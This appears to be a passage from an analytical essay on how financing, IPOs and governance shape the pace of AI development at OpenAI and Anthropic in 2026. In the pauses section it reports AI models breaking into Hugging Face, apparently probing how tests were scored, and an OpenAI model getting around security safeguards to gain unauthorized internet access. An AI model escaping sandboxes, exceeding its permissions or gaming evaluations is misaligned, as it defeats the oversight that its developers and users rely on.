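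OpenAI plans to increase its spending. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing power through 2030. The figures cover different periods, and a spending target isn't a signed contract, but both are far larger than OpenAI's revenue.

A rough calculation shows how fast that revenue would have to grow. It assumes that:

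- OpenAI spends $600 billion on computing power from 2026 to 2030.
- Revenue is $35 billion in 2026, which is about what the quarterly figures imply, and then grows by the same percentage every year.
- Staff, sales and other costs take 30% of revenue.
- The March and November rounds bring in $137 billion, all of which goes to computing power.
- Interest and taxes are zero, and money always arrives before the bills are due.

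OpenAI has to cover the remaining $463 billion with 70% of its revenue, so it needs about $661 billion in revenue over the five years. To reach that total, its revenue must grow by about 70% a year.

| Spending on computing power, 2026–2030 | Money from investors | Growth needed each year | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $137 billion | 70% | about $290 billion |
| $600 billion | none | 85% | about $410 billion |
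| $1 trillion | $137 billion | 108% | about $660 billion |

OpenAI has recently grown faster than 70% a year, but it would have to keep up that pace for four more years while its prices fall. If revenue grew by 40% a year, it would be about $195 billion short. It would then have to raise more money, renegotiate its orders or build less. Raising more money would give investors more influence, while building less would mean the slower pace that many safety advocates want.

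Altman acknowledges that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity. That belief may well be sincere, but it also means that OpenAI chose to take on much of its pressure to grow, by ordering computing power for the far larger company it expected to become.

### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that recent safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*). A listing would depend on whether the company and the public were ready. OpenAI now aims to list in 2027.

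The order of events supports him. OpenAI filed before its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and he postponed the listing afterwards, in a period when the company also paused some of its training. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, also accepts the safety explanation. He told Taube, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, that OpenAI wasn't rushing to list, because it needed to add safeguards to its latest models.

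Other academics in the same article point to the market. Reena Aggarwal of Georgetown University cites volatile share prices, high interest rates and the poor performance of SpaceX's shares after its listing that summer. Michael Ewens of Columbia Business School says banks preparing a listing hear hard questions about future margins and capital spending, and companies without good answers may pull back. OpenAI had reason to expect such questions, since leaked documents showed it had lost nearly $39 billion in 2025.

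The two explanations are compatible. Unresolved safety problems make a company harder to sell to the public, and a company with a weak financial case has a reason to emphasize safety. Altman's statement would be stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI had also reduced its need for money, but it sought about $30 billion privately. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, making a similar point about the labs' calls for a slowdown. He didn't think investors would necessarily mind unless the companies also stopped buying computing power and training models, which they weren't proposing to do.

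OpenAI's valuation in November was 11% to 17% below what it had sought, though still 47% higher than in March. A general loss of enthusiasm for AI explains this shortfall better than investors punishing OpenAI for its caution and delays. Expectations for Anthropic's valuation also fell, by about 25%, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, even though Anthropic was going ahead with its listing.

### Whether private money buys patience

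The best reply to the growth critics is that large private funding rounds free a lab from stock market pressure. A listed company publishes results every quarter, and its shares can fall within minutes if they disappoint. Private investors usually can't sell so easily, and a small group of them can agree to wait years for a return. Albergotti (2026) recalls in *The real reason not to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research laboratories without pressure from Wall Street analysts.

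This argument has some merit. OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns during its autumn fundraising and still closed the round. A public company might have found it harder to hold back the model, because managers often own shares and can see the price fall.

But OpenAI already reports to its investors every quarter. It presented its third-quarter results on 10 November 2026, and newspapers had the figures the same day. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC, the autumn round was meant as a bridge to the 2027 listing. Investors who buy in anticipation of the listing will want growth they can show to the public market, so OpenAI will face some of that market's pressure before it lists. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) says OpenAI hopes faster growth will help it regain the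 lead in the industry.

Private investors can also set conditions that someone buying a few shares on the stock exchange can't. SoftBank, for example, could make $20 billion conditional on OpenAI adopting a new corporate structure by a set date. The demands that ended OpenAI's profit cap came from private investors, when the company was still years away from a listing.

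## Anthropic's prospectus and stock market listing

Anthropic went public while OpenAI waited. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results in an amended version on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

US investors can sue a company whose prospectus contains a false statement or omits an important fact. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be accurate in its prospectus than in a blog post, at least about things people can check later, such as revenue and signed contracts.

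Risk factors, which warn investors about things that could reduce the value of the shares, are weaker evidence. A company may be sued for leaving out a danger that later arrives, and it loses almost nothing by including one that never does. So when Anthropic tells investors that something "may" happen, it reveals little about what its managers expect, and even less about what they intend.

Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Those of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, filled 38. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Paul Atkins, who chairs the US market regulator, the SEC, said he hadn't seen a company warn of "catastrophic or existential risks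 to humanity" before, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI Risk Disclosures*. Legal caution may partly explain even this warning, since Anthropic's leaders had discussed such risks in public for years and could hardly have left them out.

### Speed and safety in the prospectus

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its revenue seems to reflect this dependence. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

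The 80% figure measures how quickly customers adopt new models, so it doesn't show that a lab would lose most of its income within half a year if it stopped releasing them. Anthropic released a new flagship roughly every month in the first half of 2026, and many customers move to the latest Claude. If Anthropic had released nothing for six months, the share would have been zero even if every customer had stayed.

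The third quarter gives a better idea of that. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. (The company's preliminary figure for the third quarter was 45%.) Mowshowitz links the slowdown to people disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. But Astra came out in early September, so it can explain only the last few weeks of the quarter. OpenAI had also cut prices sharply in July, and some observers attribute the slowdown to the season. The quality of a lab's models relative to its rivals' probably does affect its revenue, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in three months when its models had disappointed customers.

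Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also warns that its safeguards "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals. Telling buyers this in advance makes it harder for them to complain later. But on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will slow the growth of capabilities only as part of an industry-wide effort, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. This is the position we would expect Anthropic to take if its speed depended on its rivals.

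The prospectus also describes how much of Anthropic's development work AI already does. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic adds that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" because models have become better at concealing their objectives.

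Claude already writes most of the code and does some of the safety research, so Anthropic relies partly on its models to check its models. This is better evidence than the warnings about measurement and that capabilities may advance faster than safety work, which are hypothetical and which a careful lawyer would have included anyway.

Anthropic's safety spending is harder to find out. The company calls safety work resource-intensive, with unclear returns, and says it must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety. It gives no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Elsewhere, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. Gan's model assumes that safety work gets 5% of all computing power. Anthropic's share of its total would be lower than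 6%, because the company also uses computing power to serve customers. One week of data can't show whether growth has given safety researchers more resources or left them with a smaller share.

Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. This supports Trout's point that people outside the lab would bear most of the cost. It is also a problem for Trout's proposal to make labs buy insurance, since insurers might not be able to sell them enough.

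### A loss that was mostly on paper

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), $72.4 billion of the loss came from the accounting treatment of convertible notes, debt that later turns into shares.

For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion in return for a note that converts into a fixed number of shares. If those shares come to be worth $5 billion, the company records a $4 billion loss because it now owes the investor something more valuable, but no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026), so most of the loss came from the increase in its value.

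The operating loss, which excludes these changes, was only $693 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power secured through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

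That price difference helps explain why labs commit so much money so far ahead. A lab that wants the option to cut back at short notice pays more for computing power, which puts it at a disadvantage against a rival with long contracts.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The highest comes from the company's amended prospectus, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) examines in detail. Journalists who used the October version reported lower totals. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* gives the New York Times count of up to $807 billion. Two other reports give smaller sums: 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), from Bulgaria, which cites Reuters, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), from Kenya.

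| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $320.0 billion | Amended prospectus, table of obligations | Mostly purchase commitments ($313.8 billion) |
| At least $417 billion | Yeni Şafak | Firm commitments since late 2025 to rent chips and servers |
| At least $518 billion | 24 Chasa | Computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it payable whatever happens |
| About $637 billion | Kahawatungu | Contracts with seven named suppliers |
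| Up to $807 billion | Muppidi and Hirsch | All the contracts, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, overall total | All purchase commitments and leases on 30 September |

Some of these figures agree more closely than they seem to. About 80% of $518 billion is $414 billion, almost the same as Yeni Şafak's figure for firm commitments. The gap between Anthropic's two totals is harder to explain. Only about $6 billion in the table of obligations isn't for purchases, so the table probably leaves out leases that haven't started yet. The $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without a fixed price.

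### What happens if growth slows

Anthropic must pay only a small part of this money, $69.8 billion, within 12 months of the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow to cover its costs that year. Its costs other than computing were about $7.5 billion in the third quarter. If they stay at that level and the whole $69.8 billion counts as a cost of the year, Anthropic will spend about $100 billion. At its starting rate of $17 billion a quarter, its revenue for the year would be $68 billion.

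| Change in revenue each quarter | Revenue over the year | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | $52 billion | Loss of $48 billion |
| Stays the same | $68 billion | Loss of $32 billion |
| Grows by 10% | $87 billion | Loss of $13 billion |
| Grows by 20% | $109 billion | Profit of $9 billion |

Anthropic would break even at growth of about 16% a quarter, a third of its most recent rate. If its sales stayed flat, it would still have to pay for most of its computing power. It also depends on a few large customers, five of which provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

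A year without growth wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, which held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised about $105 billion from its listing and a private share sale. The danger comes later, because over $825 billion of the commitments fall due after the first year, some as late as 2045. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its liquidity and increase the risk of defaults under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

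Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But Muppidi and Hirsch report that from 2027 Anthropic can end one SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice. Such clauses would make it easier for the company to slow down, if it chose to use them.

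These figures are strong evidence of pressure, but they don't show that Anthropic rushed a particular release or training run to meet a payment. Anthropic also created much of the pressure itself by taking on most of the commitments within about a year. Its financial position is much safer than OpenAI's. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1.03 for every dollar it earned, roughly half of what OpenAI spent per dollar earned.

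Pressure to earn revenue could even slow research, if a lab short of money moved chips from research to serving paying customers. But if customers used Claude less, Anthropic would have idle chips that it still had to pay for, and using them for research would cost little extra. A fall in demand could therefore speed up development, at least until the company ran short of cash.

### Who could put safety first

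Anthropic describes its governance on the cover of the prospectus as "novel". Power is divided between three groups:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and its share carries no right to profits.
- The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
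- Employees other than the founders get a special class of share, with votes on a few matters only.

Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders. According to the Los Angeles Times, this lasts until about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may put safety before profit but doesn't have to. Its directors could reject a delay because of the revenue it would cost and still meet their legal duty. OpenAI's agreement with Delaware and California is stricter on paper, because OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

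The arrangement could also fail if the founders and the Trust disagreed. The trustees might decide that the founders no longer cared enough about safety and use their board majority to change course. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear what would happen then. Mowshowitz's reading suggests the Trust could lose, because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The founders and employees have a lot of money at stake. At the offer price, the founders' combined holding of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the listing was set to make thousands of other people millionaires on paper. They would not necessarily choose profit, since many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and Jones's model implies that the rich should be the most cautious. But OpenAI's board lost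 its fight with Altman in 2023 because staff and investors opposed it, and Anthropic's staff have a formal way to do something similar.

Even a trust with secure powers might not use them for safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### The listing and its critics

Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value before the listing. In early October they thought it might be worth $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances, they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and when technology shares dropped on 5 November, some considered $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The first reduction, which came after Anthropic told investors that its growth had slowed in the third quarter, is the kind of penalty the growth critics expect. However,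 growth slowed for commercial reasons, not because of a safety delay, and investors were becoming less confident about AI companies in general.

Demand was strong. Anthropic had planned to sell shares at $70 to $78, but it set the price at $83 and sold more shares than planned. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, of which the company received $79.4 billion and the founders most of the rest. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and other business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

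In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its public purpose. Perhaps some did, but investors as a group paid more than the company had first asked, even though they knew they would have little say and that safety measures might slow the company down. This is some evidence that financial markets will fund a lab that reserves the right to be careful, though it is less clear whether they would fund one that used this right often.

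Index funds also have little choice, because they automatically buy shares in any company that joins the index they follow. One analytics firm estimated that such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to this in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 October. She warned that millions of people would become shareholders through their retirement accounts. She argued that the money was "likely to catapult the development and deployment of your technology", according to Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*. She also quoted Amodei's warning that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Warren asked for answers to ten questions by 3 November, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida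 a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). The day before trading began, she complained that Anthropic still had not answered for the threat to Americans' retirement savings and the financial system.

Her claim that the money will speed up development is plausible, but Anthropic already had enough to keep training models for some time. The new money increased its reserves by about 80%. It could pay for faster research, or it could reduce the company's need for revenue and so make it easier to wait. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra money can raise or lower the risk once AGI arrives, but it always makes AGI arrive sooner. Because Anthropic doesn't publish its safety budget, investors can't easily check where the money goes.

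If millions of people hold Anthropic shares in their retirement savings, politicians may hesitate to impose a slowdown that would reduce the shares' value. In Common Dreams' *Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial System'*, Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, warned that the companies that sell Anthropic computing power also buy its stock, and that Anthropic spends the money on their products. These investors profit from both their sales and their shares if Anthropic keeps expanding, so they are unlikely to ask it to slow down.

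### What founder control can't protect against

On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. The voting rules partly support this claim, because shareholders can't replace the founders for missing a quarterly target or for holding back a model, as Anthropic did when it delayed training one over security concerns. They can sell their shares, but a lower share price wouldn't by itself stop the company from paying its bills.

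A fall in Anthropic's share price would make new capital more expensive, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than it has ordered. Employees paid partly in shares might also leave for a rival whose shares were rising. Shareholders therefore have some influence even without votes, especially if Anthropic needs to raise money again.

Customers, creditors and rivals can put pressure on Anthropic without votes. Customers can move to a better or cheaper model, and the founders can't stop a rival from releasing one. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes Anthropic will borrow at some point, once it has earned a good credit rating. Lenders can demand payment on a fixed date and often set conditions on how a borrower runs its finances. The founders can outvote investors, but if Anthropic replaces much of that funding with debt, their votes won't release it from its obligations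 to lenders.

Founder control also prevents shareholders from forcing Anthropic to be more cautious. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who manages the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic on 15 October to delay the listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The funds had only $7 million in Anthropic at the time, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, but even shareholders who owned most of the company couldn't outvote founders who decided to speed up.

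## The pauses and delays of 2026

Founders whom shareholders can't outvote can slow down as well as speed up. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work for weeks or months while raising enormous sums. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that growth incentives leave a lab no choice. Its strength depends on what the companies stopped, whether an incident forced them to stop, and how much they gave up.

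### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* quotes the signatories as wanting the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

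The signers can see that pressure from inside, so their testimony is valuable, but it describes rivalry without specifying whether the labs compete for revenue, capital or first place. One signer, the OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments' fear of falling behind could lead them to tolerate catastrophic risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter from their official accounts, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so it wasn't a revolt against management. In June Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated pause and, according to a summary from Fudan University, repeated its argument that a lab achieves little by stopping alone. That argument may be true, but it also gives a lab a ready excuse for not slowing down.

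### OpenAI's first pause, and whether haste caused it

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. This was reinforcement learning aimed at preparing models for release, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out six days later, so the pause may not have delayed it much.

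If haste caused the break-in, the pause corrected an unsafe speed, but the published explanations don't settle whether it did. METR investigated the agents' behavior and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz drew attention to poor supervision. For months, OpenAI had trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it noticed this only after the break-in.

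Other labs had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration". Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

None of these explanations includes a deadline or a rival's launch. A hurried team is more likely to set up a test badly and leave the logs unread, but an unhurried team can do the same. To tell whether haste was a cause, an investigator would need to know the schedule, the staffing and any warnings managers had received, but METR was studying the agents, not the managers. Accidents at four labs do suggest a common cause, which could be the race or could be that models had become too capable for test environments built for weaker ones.

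### Anthropic's partial pauses and Amodei's first essay

Anthropic had already held back a finished model that year, keeping Claude Mythos from the public from February to June. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary. If he is right, this probably set a lab back more than any other voluntary delay that year, and Anthropic accepted it although no competitor had agreed to do the same. That counts against the idea that competition determines a lab's speed.

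The delay in releasing Mythos is weaker evidence of restraint than it might be, because Anthropic could still use the model internally. Mythos could also find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, so an early release might have brought lawsuits and government intervention as well as revenue.

In August, after break-ins by its own models, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests. It also paused for several weeks the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and error, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These pauses followed incidents and covered only part of its training.

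Some employees thought this was far too little. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and Axios quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he believed the company was trying its best.

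Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI was beginning to help build its successors and because the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a stronger system might do. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time well.

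Amodei wanted labs to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then wanted governments to seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluator access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can find problems, but they don't slow development by themselves. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have since given evaluators less than full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect.

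Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release fits the growth critics' prediction about competition, but it fits rivalry without a profit motive equally well.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes several readings of the essay, including that it was a marketing ploy ahead of the stock market listing. But talk of slowing down isn't obviously good marketing, since the pledges worried some of the labs' startup customers, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

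### OpenAI stops again

Later in September, an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also paused evaluations of them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said this had a "real competitive cost", but gives no figure. OpenAI set no end date when it announced the pause. A commenter on LessWrong later put the company's autumn slowdown at around six weeks, without citing a source.

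On 28 September, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior.

OpenAI gave up a product launch during a fundraising campaign, when a new flagship would have helped to justify a higher valuation. That decision is hard to reconcile with a strict growth imperative. But customers would also care about the fault, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions on their systems. Trout expects competition to discourage ordinary failures of this kind, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to be cautious.

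### A proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's next step came on 22 November, when Pachocki suggested that labs use perplexity to set shared limits on capability. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Labs could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough.

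Pachocki acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. So a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

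Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in a statement on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but Altman and Brockman wanted labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Without shared standards, they wrote, caution puts a company "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*). They did not specify the first limit or say who would verify compliance or punish a breach.

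OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of capability to a certain rate per year. OpenAI then spent three years releasing models faster and faster. Its promise to publish its perplexity figures, which are commercially sensitive, is new. If rivals trusted the figures, they would learn more about progress that is now hidden, and hidden progress is one of the main obstacles to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

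### Anthropic's six weeks

A few hours before OpenAI's statement, Amodei published a second essay. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

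Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

The safety margin appears to have grown. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These changes take substantial resources and are harder to fake than an announced date.

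Outsiders can't check the date. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November plan, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. A LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The best evidence that the date really moved is the October prospectus, where Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" and had a legal reason to be accurate.

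| Slowdown | Length | Incident behind it | What continued | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | None | Internal use | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Yes | Sales; Astra came out on 3 September | A quarter of production engineering projects put on hold |
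| Anthropic pauses outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Yes | Less risky training and sales | No figure |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | No end date announced | Yes | Sales of existing models | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | Unauthorized behavior by the model | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | A planned October launch |
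| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | None | Sales and smaller research | No figure |

Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports an interview in which Brockman said OpenAI had halted engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems. Only Anthropic slowed down without an incident or a misbehaving model prompting it, and neither company stopped selling. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, when the training it had delayed could already have begun under its original plan. By the end of the month, it had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

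According to the growth-critical account, a lab under pressure will protect its current revenue and cut elsewhere. These slowdowns mostly fit that pattern. Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are the exceptions, because in both cases a lab withheld a model that customers might have paid for.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise alone doesn't show that investors reward caution. To isolate the effect of one announcement, an analyst has to estimate how much the price would have moved without it.

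Technology shares were rising anyway. The Nasdaq index gained 1.4% that day, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/30/2026* (2026). AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower* reports that Alphabet gained 7.35%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up almost 9% by mid-afternoon. Subtracting the Nasdaq's gain leaves about 14.5 percentage points that could be due to the essay, while subtracting CoreWeave's leaves only about 7.

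The right comparison depends on how strongly Anthropic's shares usually respond when other AI shares rise. Nobody could estimate that reliably, because the shares were only on their seventh day of trading. They had also gained 10.98% in the previous session, before the essay came out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

The timing of the day's rise suggests another cause. Axios had the story at 9:07 a.m. New York time, before trading began. The shares were up 8.5% at 11:30, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026), published at 3:48 p.m., reports them up 11%, at $102. They gained about $4.45 more by the close at 4 p.m., so roughly 30% of the day's rise came in the last few minutes.

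Such a late jump more likely came from index funds than from a new reaction to an essay published that morning. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, so index funds had to buy. Investors who expected this could have bought earlier in the day, which may also explain part of the morning's rise.

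The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay. If investors did respond to the essay, they may have liked Amodei's proposal for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. The price therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution, but neither the price nor the listing shows the penalty that the growth critics predict. In the listing, buyers who could have read about the delay paid more than Anthropic had first asked.

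### What six weeks could cost

A rough calculation gives a sense of what Anthropic put at risk. Suppose its revenue grows by 45% a quarter, close to its latest rate, and the delay pushes the whole revenue curve back by six weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so every quarter then brings in what it would have brought in 6/13 of a quarter earlier. If g is growth per quarter and d is the delay in weeks, the share of revenue lost is

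1 − 1 / (1 + g)^(d/13)

With g = 0.45 and d = 6, the denominator is about 1.19 and the loss is about 16%, or about $4 billion in a quarter that would have brought in $25 billion.

| Growth per quarter | Revenue lost with a six-week delay | Revenue lost with a twelve-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 29% |
| 20% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 4% | 8% |

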